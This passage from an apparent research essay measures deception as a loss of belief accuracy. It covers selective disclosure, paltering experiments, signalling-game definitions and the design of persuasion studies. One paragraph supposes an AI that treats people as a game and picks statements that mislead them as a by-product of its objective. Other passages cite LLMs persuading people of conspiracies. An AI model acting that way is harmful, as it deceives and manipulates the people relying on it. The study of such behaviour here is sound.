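which is never negative, while a lie leaves the true state with a probability of zero. Most listeners do more than this. They also ask why the speaker chose these words, and they treat examples as typical of whatever the speaker left out. A true statement can mislead them through either kind of inference.

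### Three successes out of ten

Suppose a good drug works for 70% of patients and a poor one for 40%. A doctor thinks a new drug is equally likely to be good or poor. The drug is poor, and it worked for four of the ten patients the manufacturer tried it on. A sales representative tells the doctor about three patients for whom it worked.

If the doctor treats the three patients as a random sample, three successes have a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343, for a good drug and 0.4³, or 0.064, for a poor one. Her probability that the drug is poor falls to 0.064/(0.064 + 0.343), or 0.16.

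A more suspicious doctor knows that there were ten patients and that the representative picks out successes, always reporting three if there are at least three. She therefore learns only that the drug worked for at least three of the ten. That happens with 99.8% of good drugs and 83% of poor ones, so it is weak evidence that the drug is good.

| What the doctor hears | Probability that the drug is poor | Accuracy gain |
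|---|---|---|
| "Three successes", which she takes as a random sample | 0.16 | −1.67 bits |
| "Three successes", which she knows the sender picked | 0.45 | −0.14 bits |
| All ten results | 0.87 | +0.80 bits |

The suspicious doctor's belief still becomes slightly less accurate on this occasion. But over many poor drugs she would gain an average of about 0.05 bits per drug, because sometimes the representative can't find three successes and she becomes 99% sure that the drug is poor.

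The doctor's protection depends on knowing how many patients there were. If there had been only five, three successes would have been better evidence of a good drug, and a calibrated doctor would have lost 0.86 bits. With 20 patients, almost any drug would produce three successes, so she would lose 0.003 bits. A doctor who wrongly thinks there were only three patients loses 1.67 bits, no matter how suspicious she is of salespeople.

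In practice, receivers often can't check how much evidence the sender had. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that a sender can use a simple strategy to do nearly as well as possible. The sender claims a state that may be better than the real one, then shows a large body of data that looks as data from that state should. The representative could do this by reporting four successes and two failures, close to the 70% success rate of a good drug. A trusting doctor would lose 0.74 bits, less than from the three successes, but the report would look much less hand-picked. Collecting more data helps such a sender even if the data add little information, because a bigger pool makes it easier to assemble a convincing selection.

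Senders can also choose how to present a number. Suppose a treatment reduces the risk of a heart attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A leaflet could truthfully say that the treatment halves the risk of a heart attack and causes one extra case of serious bleeding per 1,000 patients. The benefit sounds much larger than the harm, although the two changes are the same size. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* cites evidence that articles in the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* mixed relative and absolute risks like this about a third of the time, typically using relative risks for benefits. People who write health advice may simply be copying the journals.

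### Choosing the receiver

The representative told both doctors the same thing, but the doctors' scores differ by about 1.5 bits. Anyone who reports a statement's accuracy gain therefore has to specify the receiver. The receiver could be someone who takes the statement at face value, someone who knows how the sender selects what to say, or the people who actually heard it.

A trusting receiver is a sensible choice if the audience includes people with no experience of the sender, or if the purpose is to find out what would happen to someone who relied on the statement. It also requires no knowledge of the sender's habits. But it treats harmless exaggeration as harmful. Sobel discusses a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which every sender exaggerates in a predictable way, so a rational receiver can work out the exact truth. Only receivers who take the claims literally are deceived.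 The same exaggerated claim would therefore score well with rational receivers and badly with trusting ones.

A suspicious receiver who knows the sender's policy is calibrated, so one can calculate the score from records of what senders say in each state. This receiver is the right choice for measuring how much information a message contains. Using the same receiver to judge conduct, however, gives notorious senders better scores for the same behaviour. This doctor loses 0.14 bits when the representative has a reputation for picking successes, and much more when a normally honest representative does it once. The difference in harm is real, but few people would call the notorious sender more honest.

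Suspicion can also reduce accuracy. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) ran a game in which a judge decides whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. A contestant sees all the sticks, shows the judge one of them, and wins if the judge decides that the average is above five inches. Suppose the stick shown is six inches long and every length is equally likely. A judge who thinks the contestant picked at random should raise the probability that the average is above five inches from 50% to 58%. But a judge who is sure that the contestant showed the longest stick should lower it to 4%, since the other four must all be shorter than six inches.

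Barnett and colleagues first asked 723 people which stick they would expect a contestant to show from an example set, then had them act as the judge. About two thirds expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence. In this group, a stick that only weakly favoured the contestant's side reduced average belief in that side to 34.7, on a slider where 50 was neutral, while the others averaged 50.1. If we read the slider as a probability, and the sticks did average more than five inches, the same true evidence made the suspicious group's beliefs about 0.53 bits less accurate and left the accuracy of the others' beliefs essentially unchanged. Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people to be suspicious or trusting, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid.

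Neither group moved as far as its assumptions implied, which is a reason to measure real audiences instead of assuming ideal ones. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment much like the drug example. Senders saw the true state and one or more random signals about it. They could show the receiver one or three of these signals, but couldn't fake any. Receivers tried to guess the state, while senders wanted the guess to be as high as possible. Senders had either exactly as many signals as they could show, or 10, or 50. Both players knew how many signals the sender had and how many could be shown.

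Receivers became more sceptical of the same evidence when the sender had more signals to choose from, so they understood at least part of the problem. But they didn't discount the evidence enough, and their guesses were too high in every version of the game. Their mistakes were about as large when senders selected evidence as when senders withheld it, but selection did more damage overall because it happened more often. A real audience in the doctor's position would therefore probably lose more than 0.14 bits but less than 1.67.

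Most senders in the experiment showed something close to their best signals. A minority did so only when the state was high. When it was low, they avoided showing high signals that could mislead the receiver, even though every signal was genuine. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", seem to have cared about the receiver's final beliefs as well as the truth of what they showed. Their restraint made senders' messages more informative on average than the theory predicted.

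Measuring the real audience's beliefs is the best way to find out what effect a statement had. It is less suited to judging the sender, who may have been unable to foresee an unusual misreading. Regulators therefore ask how a reasonable person would understand a claim, but Sobel points out that a reasonable receiver could be credulous, fully rational or something in between, and the choice affects what counts as deceptive. It helps to report both the real audience's score and a calibrated receiver's, because the gap between them is the part of the loss that the audience could have avoided with better knowledge of the sender.

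### Experiments on paltering

Rogers and colleagues define paltering as actively making true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by omission, in which the deceiver just fails to correct or inform someone. In their main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land worth up to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer, secretly working for the researchers, planned to develop it commercially. All the students knew that the buyer ran a residential firm, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether the plan was commercial.

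The buyer told some sellers the truth and lied to others by saying that the plan was residential. The buyer paltered with the rest, misleading them with true remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| The buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
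| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

These sellers formed nearly the same beliefs whether the misleading answer was true (paltering) or false (lying), and the differences were not statistically significant.

Paltering left sellers with less accurate beliefs than the truthful answer did. It is less clear whether it also left their beliefs less accurate than before they asked, because the experiment had no group that received no answer. Sellers who knew they were dealing with a residential firm may already have expected housing, so the palter could have either misled them or kept them from correcting an existing mistake.

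In another experiment, 98 pairs of participants negotiated by online chat. Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. Afterwards, 83% of sellers in the paltering group wrongly believed that the buyer planned to build housing, compared with 38% in the honest group. The real effect of paltering may be larger, since only 51% of buyers in the honest group told the truth and 20% paltered without being asked to. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers in the paltering group made about $1.6 million more on paper. But 15% of pairs in that group failed to reach a deal, compared with 2% in the honest group, so the paltering buyers had no advantage on average when all pairs were counted.

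Many people consider paltering more acceptable than lying. In an experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When they could mislead the buyer with a true remark about how smoothly the car drove, 71% did so, compared with 55% when they had to claim that it had never had problems, even though the lie was more likely to earn them a bonus. After the online negotiation, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they knew the truth. The buyers could point out that their words were true, but the sellers judged the impression those words had left, which is also what an accuracy score measures.

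One of the five researchers, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, an online record of who handled the data for *Artful Paltering*, three of her four co-authors report that she helped collect data only for a preliminary survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

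A true statement can mislead just as badly when nobody intends it to. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, studied a page of "diabetes myths" on the American Diabetes Association's website. One supposed myth was that diabetes makes people more prone to colds and other illnesses. The page first denied this, and only later mentioned that people with diabetes are more likely to develop serious complications from flu. Readers expect the most relevant point to come first, so they could easily conclude that diabetes has little effect on the immune system.

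Powell and colleagues gave 296 people either the myths or the same topics phrased as neutral questions. Some also read the association's explanations, and others read versions the researchers had rewritten to put the important points first and remove distractions. Everyone then judged ten statements about diabetes as true or false. The association's explanations made people less accurate than no explanation did. After reading the myth about illness with the original explanation, 41% correctly agreed that people with diabetes have a compromised immune system and are more likely to get serious infections. With the rewritten explanation, 76% did.

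Unlike the land negotiation, this study can show a loss of accuracy relative to people's starting beliefs. In earlier research by the same group, people who had read only the neutral questions did as well on the test as people who had read nothing, so their scores are a reasonable stand-in for the accuracy of those starting beliefs. The rewritten explanations reversed the loss of accuracy caused by the myths but didn't raise accuracy significantly above that starting point. However, the study isn't a pure case of misleading with the truth, because the original explanation was false on some readings. Powell and colleagues note that "another illness" could include pneumonia, which people with diabetes are more likely to get.

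### Selected evidence and unlucky evidence

A negative score doesn't show that the sender selected the evidence, because complete and honest evidence sometimes supports the wrong conclusion. About one poor drug in six would work for at least six patients out of ten, and a full report would then make a calibrated doctor's beliefs less accurate. If a poor drug happened to work for seven, she would lose 1.86 bits from hearing all ten results, more than the trusting doctor lost when the representative picked out three successes.

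Comparing the receiver's beliefs with those that all the sender's evidence would have produced separates the two causes. This is the baseline suggested earlier for advisers. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the true state, $e$ its probability for a calibrated receiver who sees everything the sender had, and $q$ the actual receiver's posterior. Then

$$\log_2\frac{q}{p} = \log_2\frac{e}{p} + \log_2\frac{q}{e}$$

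The $e/p$ part is the effect of the evidence itself, and it is negative when the evidence happened to point away from the truth. The $q/e$ part is the effect of how the sender reported the evidence and how the receiver understood the report. The scores for a poor drug are as follows.

| Results and report | Effect of the evidence | Effect of the reporting | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 succeed, full report | +0.80 | 0 | +0.80 |
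| 4 of 10 succeed, "three successes", trusting doctor | +0.80 | −2.47 | −1.67 |
| 4 of 10 succeed, "three successes", suspicious doctor | +0.80 | −0.94 | −0.14 |
| 7 of 10 succeed, full report | −1.86 | 0 | −1.86 |
| 7 of 10 succeed, "three successes", trusting doctor | −1.86 | +0.20 | −1.67 |

The suspicious doctor lost only 0.14 bits, but the full report would have left her 0.94 bits better off. Although she avoided most of the harm from the selected evidence, she still didn't get the information the representative had.

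In the last row, selection gets a small positive score. Seven successes in ten are slightly stronger evidence for a good drug than three in three, so leaving out seven patients left the doctor slightly less wrong than a full report would have. The representative couldn't have known this and doesn't deserve credit for it. To remove this luck, we can average the loss from the reporting over both states, weighting each state by its probability given all the evidence. This average is the divergence $D(e, q)$, where $e$ and $q$ now stand for the full sets of probabilities, and it can't be negative. It is 1.81 bits when the representative had four successes and about 0.002 bits when there were seven. At least for a doctor who takes the report as a random sample, "three successes" badly misrepresents the first set of results but happens to summarize the second fairly.

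When $e$ is calculated from Bayes' theorem, the effect of the reporting includes the receiver's own mistakes, since someone who sees all ten results may still misread them. An experimenter can allow for this by showing the complete evidence to a similar group and using their beliefs for $e$. The difference between the groups is then due to what the sender left out or how they presented it.

The comparison also requires all the evidence the sender had, which outsiders can rarely get unless someone kept a record, such as a register of every trial. Even a complete record can't reveal selection that took place before the evidence existed. If the manufacturer suspected that the drug was useless for older patients, it might have tested the drug only on younger ones. A full report of those results would score zero for the effect of the reporting, but the doctor would still be wrong about her older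 patients.

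## Deciding whether a loss of accuracy is deception

A negative accuracy gain shows that a signal misled someone, but not that anyone deceived them. The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but the keys weren't there. He argued that he had still deceived his son, as the dictionary definition implies. Krstić objects in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2023) that misperceiving and miscalculating also cause false beliefs, so deceiving must involve more than causing a false belief. He thinks people can deceive without intending to, but not by mistake.

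Most accounts agree that a deceptive signal misleads, and not by accident. They disagree about what rules out an accident, which could be that the sender benefits from misleading, expects to mislead, or intends to.

### Benefit to the sender

In Skyrms's 2010 book, misinformation is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. As Fallis and Lewis explain, he measures the benefit and the expense by comparing each player's payoff with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the true state for certain.

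The sender's benefit replaces the intention required by the traditional definition. If misleading a receiver benefits the sender, evolution or learning will tend to reinforce it, even if the sender has no thoughts about anyone's beliefs. In *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, Davis interprets "reward" mechanically, as whatever makes a behavior happen more often.

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they think he compares the sender's payoff with the wrong alternative. They show this with a new version of the mating game in which half the females are terrestrial and half are amphibious. The table gives the female's payoff first and the male's second.

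| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious female | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The females have three signals, which we can call "terrestrial", "amphibious" and "hello". Terrestrial females send "terrestrial" three quarters of the time and "hello" otherwise. Amphibious females send "terrestrial" 3/8 of the time, "amphibious" 3/8 of the time and "hello" the remaining quarter. Males respond as well as they can given these frequencies, so an amphibious female can expect the following results.

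| Her signal | His probability that she is amphibious | Accuracy gain | Where he takes her | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrestrial" | 1/3 | −0.58 bits | dry land | 4 |
| "Amphibious" | 1 | +1.00 bit | water | 0 |
| "Hello" | 1/2 | 0 | beach | 12 |

Her signal "terrestrial" is deceptive by Skyrms's test. It misleads the male, and she gets 4 while he gets 0. If he had known her type, she would have got 0 and he would have got 10. But she would have got 12 by sending "hello", which wouldn't have misled him at all. Her benefit explains why she would rather send "terrestrial" than "amphibious", but not why she ever sends it when she could send "hello".

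Evolution would not preserve the misleading signal either. In the model of evolution that Skyrms usually uses, a signal becomes more common in a given state if its payoff is above the average for that state, and rarer if its payoff is below it. Amphibious females have an average payoff of 4.5, and signalling "terrestrial" gives them only 4, so that signal becomes rarer among them.

Looking at the whole policy doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on what the females did before. Their average payoff under the policy is 8.25, compared with 6 if they always revealed their type and 12 if they always sent the same signal. If they used to reveal their type, the higher payoff could explain the change. If they used to send the same signal every time, the change made them worse off, and the misleading signal looks like a mistake.

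Skyrms's comparison can also miss deception. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, there are three types of female, and each would do best if the male knew her type. So far they have only two signals, one for terrestrial females and one that amphibious and purely aquatic females share. An amphibious female gets 2 from the shared signal and 5 from passing herself off as terrestrial. She would get 10 if the male knew the truth, so by Skyrms's test she doesn't benefit from misleading him. But 5 is the most she can get with the signals available, so the misleading signal spreads. When two in seven amphibious females send it, it lowers the male's probability of the truth from 1/3 to 2/9, a loss of 0.58 bits. Fallis and Lewis count this as deception. The deception is temporary, because once more than half of amphibious females send the signal, it is more common among them than among females overall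 and no longer misleads a calibrated male.

### What reinforces the signal

Fallis and Lewis therefore want something that reinforces the misleading signal. The signal might be part of an equilibrium, it might give the sender a higher payoff than the sender's average in that state, or it might belong to a policy with a higher payoff than the sender's previous one. A signal can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, and Fallis and Lewis admit that they don't have necessary and sufficient conditions.

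One of Fallis and Lewis's examples shows that the gap matters. They say that the misleading signal in System 1.2 is deceptive because the system is an equilibrium that gives every female the highest possible payoff. But amphibious females get the same payoff from their accurate signal, so nothing favours the misleading signal over the accurate one. Fallis and Lewis consider a similar worry, that the females could have settled on an equilibrium with no misleading signals, and reply that many of the possible equilibria include them. Their reply shows that misleading signals can persist, but not that they persist because they mislead. Davis sets a higher standard by looking for signals that something has optimized to make the receiver's predictions wrong.

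The most useful comparison when applying the condition is between the misleading signal and the signal that would have benefited the sender most without misleading. If the misleading signal benefits the sender more, the sender has a reason to mislead; otherwise, the misleading signal needs another explanation.

### Whether the receiver has to lose

Skyrms's definition also requires that the signal harm the receiver, although he thought this requirement mattered little. Fallis and Lewis would drop it. White lies are deceptive even though people often tell them to spare someone embarrassment or upsetting news. A further condition, beyond a loss of accuracy, is also meant to explain why anyone sends the signal, and harm to the receiver doesn't help to explain that.

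Birch adds a practical reason. If biologists build harm into the definition, they won't look for cases in which an animal benefits from being deceived, and he thinks there is at least one. Pied babblers, birds of southern Africa that breed in groups, give a purring call when they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate it with food by the age of 14 days. Just after the young leave the nest, adults also purr without food in the minutes after an alarm call, and the fledglings come towards them and away from the predator. The call presumably makes a fledgling's beliefs less accurate on the question "Is there food?", but it may also save the fledgling's life.

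Birch uses the case to support his own definition, which treats deception as a kind of exploitation. On this definition, the receiver responds as it does because the response has benefited it in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable. The sender's strategy must also have survived partly because that response benefits the sender. The fledgling approaches because purring has meant food, not because approaching is a good way to escape predators. The definition covers the *Photuris* firefly even after males have adjusted, because males approach the flash only to mate. The adjusted male's accuracy gain is positive, so the accuracy-based definition doesn't count the flash as deceptive. Birch's definition is therefore a rival to the accuracy-based one, not a condition to add to it.

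Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that the sender doesn't have to benefit either. They borrow a classification of human lies by who gains from them. A selfish lie helps the liar and hurts the target, and some white lies help both. But people also tell spiteful lies, which hurt both, and altruistic lies, which hurt the liar and help the target. In the experiment behind the classification, a fair number of participants were willing to hurt themselves a little by lying if the lie helped someone else a lot.

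Artiga and Paternotte rely on function instead of payoffs. Something's function is the effect that explains why it exists. The heart makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is why hearts evolved. A signal is deceptive if its function is to mislead others and it succeeds. A capuchin monkey that mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator misleads the others with its alarm call. This is an error rather than deception, because the call exists thanks to the times it warned of real predators, which were frequent enough. For human acts, the function can come from an intention.

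For animals, the two approaches differ less than they seem to, because Fallis and Lewis follow Skyrms in counting benefits to the sender's genes. A signal that harms an animal but saves its relatives can still pass the benefit test. The difference matters more for people, and Fallis and Lewis accept that their framework may not cover a lie that brings the liar no benefit of any kind.

### Undermining a signal or misusing it

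Two other accounts replace the requirement that the receiver be misled. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that help maintain it from uses that would undermine it if they became more common. A male vervet monkey may give a false alarm call to interfere with a rival's arrival. If most alarm calls were false, monkeys would have little reason to heed them, so on this account the call is deceptive.

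This fits familiar lies well, but Fallis and Lewis find exceptions in both directions. In System 1.2, males would respond exactly as before even if every amphibious female always sent the misleading signal, so the misleading use undermines nothing. But if amphibious females sent their accurate signal more than 8/9 of the time, males would stop taking them to the beach. On Fallis and Lewis's reading of "undermine", then, the accurate use is the deceptive one. Godfrey-Smith put the idea informally, and another reading might avoid this result.

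Gregory McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) compares a sender with the rest of the population. As Fallis and Lewis describe his account, a sender misuses a signal if a receiver who knows only the average sender's habits would give the truth a lower probability, and some falsehood a higher one, than a receiver who knows that sender's own habits. For example, someone who says "I love you" without meaning it can fool people only because most people who say it do mean it. Misuse is deception if it benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

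A sender can misuse a signal, in McWhirter's sense, and still inform the receiver. Suppose an average sender's signal moves a receiver's probabilities for three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but one unusual sender never uses it in the third state. When she sends it in the first state, the receiver gains 0.26 bits. A receiver who knew her habits would have gained 0.58 bits, so she counts as misusing the signal even though it brought the receiver closer to the truth. McWhirter's account also implies that nobody deceives if all senders behave alike, however often they mislead. It measures how much information the receiver loses by not knowing who sent the signal, here 0.32 bits, which is useful to know but a poor test of deception.

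### What the sender expected

The forum post *What counts as a lie?* defines deception as "misinformation on expectation". A sender deceives if she expects her statement to make the receiver more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it. This condition depends on the sender's beliefs and doesn't involve payoffs.

Let $s_i$ be the sender's probability for state $i$, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the receiver's prior and posterior as she predicts them. Then

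$$\text{expected gain} = \sum_i s_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

and a statement is deceptive if this is negative. It is the same average as before, with the sender's probabilities in place of the real frequencies. It equals $D(s, p) - D(s, q)$, so if she can predict his reaction, she expects to inform him when her statement will bring his beliefs closer to hers. If she is unsure how he will react, she can average over the reactions she thinks possible.

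The expected and actual gains can have different signs. Suppose the wife says "It's raining", knowing that this will raise her husband's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9. Her own probability is 0.9 in the first two rows below and only 0.3 in the last two, where she wants him to bring the umbrella anyway.

| Her probability of rain | Weather | Expected gain | Actual gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
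| 0.9 | rain | +0.53 bits | +0.85 bits | she informs him |
| 0.9 | dry | +0.53 bits | −2.32 bits | honest mistake |
| 0.3 | rain | −1.37 bits | +0.85 bits | attempted deception that informs him |
| 0.3 | dry | −1.37 bits | −2.32 bits | deception |

The −1.37 is 0.3 × 0.85 − 0.7 × 2.32. If it is raining, her husband is better informed, but only because she was wrong about the weather. The actual gain alone would then make her look better than a wife who sincerely reported rain and was mistaken. *What counts as a lie?* classifies her statement as deceptive whatever the weather, because its definition depends only on what she expected. On the traditional view that deception must succeed, she deceives him only if it is dry.

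The condition also covers people who claim to know more than they do. If the wife has no idea about the weather and says "It's raining" anyway, her expected gain is −0.74 bits. She doesn't believe her statement is false, so on the traditional definition she isn't deceiving him. But she can predict that he will end up far more confident than she is, and that on average this will make his beliefs less accurate. Even if she thinks rain is 60% likely, her expected gain is −0.42 bits. It seems harsh to call this deception if she was only careless, but it seems fair if she saw that he would take her word for it and could just as easily have said "probably".

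Expected gain, like actual gain, needs a suitable baseline. The used-car seller's false claim "I never had it inspected" has an expected gain of zero relative to the buyer's prior beliefs. The definition therefore counts it as deception only if the baseline is what the buyer would have believed had the seller said nothing.

The opposite problem arises with the husband who becomes less sure of rain whatever his wife says. If she knows it is raining, every answer has a negative expected gain, but it would be absurd to call them all deceptive. It also helps to ask whether she expected another available answer to leave him with more accurate beliefs. Sobel's definition applies a similar test to the actual result.

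### The cardiologist

*What counts as a lie?* also considers a simpler definition, on which a statement is deceptive if the sender expects it to move the receiver's beliefs away from the sender's own. This usually gives the same answer, but it fails when the receiver is an expert. A patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist may expect the doctor to become confident of a specific diagnosis that the patient has no particular reason to believe. The patient then expects the doctor's beliefs to move away from the patient's own but closer to the truth.

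Suppose there are two possible problems, and patient and doctor both start at 0.5 for each. The patient expects that the doctor, after hearing the symptoms, will give 0.9 to whichever problem is real. The divergence from the patient's beliefs to the doctor's is zero at first and will be 0.74 bits afterwards, whichever diagnosis the doctor makes, so the simpler definition counts an honest description of symptoms as deceptive. The expected gain, however, is +0.85 bits, because the doctor's probability for the real problem will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in either case.

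The formula for the expected gain has to use, for each state, the beliefs the receiver would reach if that state were true. A patient who used the same diagnosis for every state, such as 0.9 for the first problem, would get −0.74 bits and wrongly conclude that honesty would mislead the doctor. This matters whenever the receiver knows something the sender doesn't, such as how to read an X-ray or whether a witness has an alibi.

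### What intention adds

A sender can expect to mislead without aiming to. A doctor who has to list a drug's rare side effects may know that a nervous patient will overestimate the danger. The expected gain in accuracy about the drug's safety could be negative, but few people would say that the doctor is deceiving the patient. Requiring an intention to mislead excludes this case. It also distinguishes someone who chose words because they would mislead from someone who merely accepted that they would, which matters for blame.

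In *Deception as a Bridging Concept*, Chadwick and Stanyer (2021) argue that neither an intention to deceive nor false information is in itself deception in the media. They say researchers have to show empirically that the intention led people to adopt false beliefs. This standard is demanding, but it guards against assuming that a propaganda campaign worked because somebody designed it to.

The requirement makes no sense for many animals, yet biologists regard the firefly's mimicry as a central example of deception. With cleverer animals, it is often impossible to tell whether the requirement is met. Artiga and Paternotte describe Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. Yeroen may have wanted Nikkie to think he was badly hurt, or he may just have learned that limping near Nikkie kept him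 out of trouble.

Women in Renaissance Venice were in a similar position. They used an extract of the belladonna plant to widen their pupils, which people considered beautiful. One explanation of the attraction is that pupils also widen with sexual arousal, so the women looked aroused. If so, the extract worked by creating a false impression, though the women only wanted to look beautiful. Krstić counts this as deception because the function of using the extract was to mislead. That verdict depends on the explanation being correct, which is harder to establish than what the women wanted.

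Krstić also thinks that if deception had to be intentional, self-deception would be close to impossible. To deceive herself intentionally, a person would have to set out to believe something she already thinks is false, without noticing what she was doing. His book *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) offers a single account of both kinds of deception. He first planned to treat deception as a form of manipulation, but changed his mind after reading work by Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte.

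AI systems raise the same difficulty. *What counts as a lie?* points out that an AI may lack the internal structure that would let us attribute human-like intentions to it, yet still select information that misleads people. Its examples are AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and Gato, an AI trained on many tasks. A similar system that treated people as another game to master could choose whatever statements got them to act in ways that served its objective, and mislead them as a by-product.

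Expected gain avoids the question of intention, but it still requires a sender that represents both the state of the world and what the receiver will believe. If a system predicts only what people will do in response to its statements, its expected gain can't be calculated unless an observer attributes probabilities to it. Sender benefit suits such a system better, because training may have reinforced its misleading statements whether or not it represents anyone's beliefs.

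### What evidence each condition needs

Someone who has measured only the receiver's beliefs can call a signal misleading, but needs evidence about the sender to call it deceptive. Birch doubts that biologists could show even that a signal is misleading by applying a scoring rule in the field. If the receiver is calibrated, though, they would only have to count how often animals send the signal in each state.

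To show that the sender benefits from misleading, one has to know how much the sender would have gained from other signals in the same state, including at least one that wouldn't have misled. A company that made money by misleading its customers might have sold just as much with an honest advertisement. One also needs some evidence that the benefit affects what the sender does, for instance that the signal becomes rarer when it stops benefiting the sender. A sender can also mislead on purpose and gain nothing by it on average, like the paltering buyers in the online land negotiation.

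Showing that an animal's signal has the function of misleading requires evidence that the signal spread or survived because it misled. The first *Photuris* female to copy the mating signal had no such history, so on this account she misled the male without deceiving him. A trick that someone invents on the spot can still count as deception if the person intends it to mislead.

Godfrey-Smith's test requires an estimate of how receivers would respond if a use of the signal became more common. McWhirter's test requires separate records for one sender and for the population. A test for harm requires measuring what the receiver gained or lost by acting on the signal. Harm is worth reporting separately even if it isn't part of the definition of deception, because people who object to a misleading statement often care most about its consequences.

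Calculating the expected gain requires the sender's probabilities for the states and the sender's prediction of how the receiver would react, both from when the sender chose the signal. It does not require knowing which state was true, but finding out what a sender believed is difficult. A company's tests of how customers understand a claim would be good evidence of what it expected. If the tests showed that most customers drew a false conclusion and the company published the claim unchanged, it could not plausibly say that the misunderstanding was unexpected.

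Showing that a sender intended to deceive requires evidence of why they chose the signal. It would help most to know whether they would still have chosen it if it were not going to mislead anyone. The doctor would still have listed the side effects to a patient who was certain to understand them. A company that rewrites a claim each time customers start to interpret it correctly is probably trying to mislead them.

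## Measuring belief change in people

The examples so far gave the receiver's probabilities. With real people, researchers have to ask for them and separate the effect of the message from everything else that can change an answer. Simulated listeners are cheaper, but only experiments on people can show how well they substitute for real ones.

### Designing the experiment

A complete experiment has six steps.

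1. Choose questions with known answers, and list the possible answers to each.
2. Ask participants how probable they think each answer is.
3. Decide at random whether the persuader argues for the true answer or a false one.
4. Give a control group the same questions without a persuader.
5. Ask everyone for their probabilities again, calculate each person's accuracy gain, and subtract the control group's average gain.
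6. Ask a third time after some days or weeks, then tell everyone the right answers.

The first step rules out political questions without a true answer. A study should also include both true and false claims. If every claim is a false conspiracy theory, a message that makes people doubt everything will look informative. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in the second experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, where half of the conspiracy questions were about real conspiracies, such as tobacco companies hiding evidence that smoking is deadly.

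Random assignment is needed because a persuader with a free choice would often pick the side with the better arguments. It also works best with people whose beliefs can move in either direction. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. If they had tried to convince sceptics and dissuade believers, differences between the two groups could have been mistaken for differences between true and false arguments.

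Costello and colleagues had no control group, so nobody can be sure how much persuasion changed belief in each direction. In their first experiment, belief rose by about 14 points in one group and fell by about 12 in the other. People were assigned to the groups at random, so persuasion is the only good explanation for the 26-point gap. But if belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, perhaps because people had thought harder about the theory, then persuasion raised it by 16 points in one group and lowered it by 10 in the other.

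Liu and colleagues had a control group but skipped the second step. They asked for answers only after each conversation and compared them with the answers of people who took the quiz alone. This design avoids committing people to an answer before the persuader starts. But it measures only the difference between two group averages, so it can't show how many people the persuader moved from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse.

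### Asking for probabilities and paying for honest ones

Many persuasion studies ask how strongly people agree with a statement. The answers are hard to score for accuracy because "somewhat agree" could mean a probability of 0.6 to one person and 0.9 to another. A stated probability has a fixed meaning, so an experimenter can check whether about 80% of the claims that people give a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true.

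The wording of the scale matters too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants picked one of two answers and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%, where 0 meant they had no idea. A confidence of $c$ in the chosen answer therefore corresponds to a probability of $(1+c)/2$. A confidence of 20% means a probability of 0.6, but an analyst who read it as a probability of 0.2 would conclude that the participant thought their answer was probably wrong.

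Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to think and to report what they believe instead of what the experimenter seems to want. For probabilities, the payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, or people can earn more by exaggerating. One method for two-option questions is to give each participant a chance of winning a bonus equal to

$$1 - (1-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave to the true answer. Someone who is 70% sure wins 79% of the time, by their own estimate, if they report 0.7. They expect to win only 70% of the time if they claim to be certain, and 75% if they say 0.5. This is the Brier score turned into a lottery. It is more practical for payment than log-loss, which has no upper limit, but the experimenter can still use log-loss to analyse the answers.

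Liu and colleagues paid each participant £5 and gave £10 bonuses to the quiz takers with the most correct answers. The bonuses rewarded people for choosing the answer they thought was more likely, but not for reporting their confidence honestly. The other two sets of experiments didn't pay for accuracy, so their participants had little reason to resist a persuader they only half believed, or to avoid the ends of the scale.

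### Equal influence, opposite effects on accuracy

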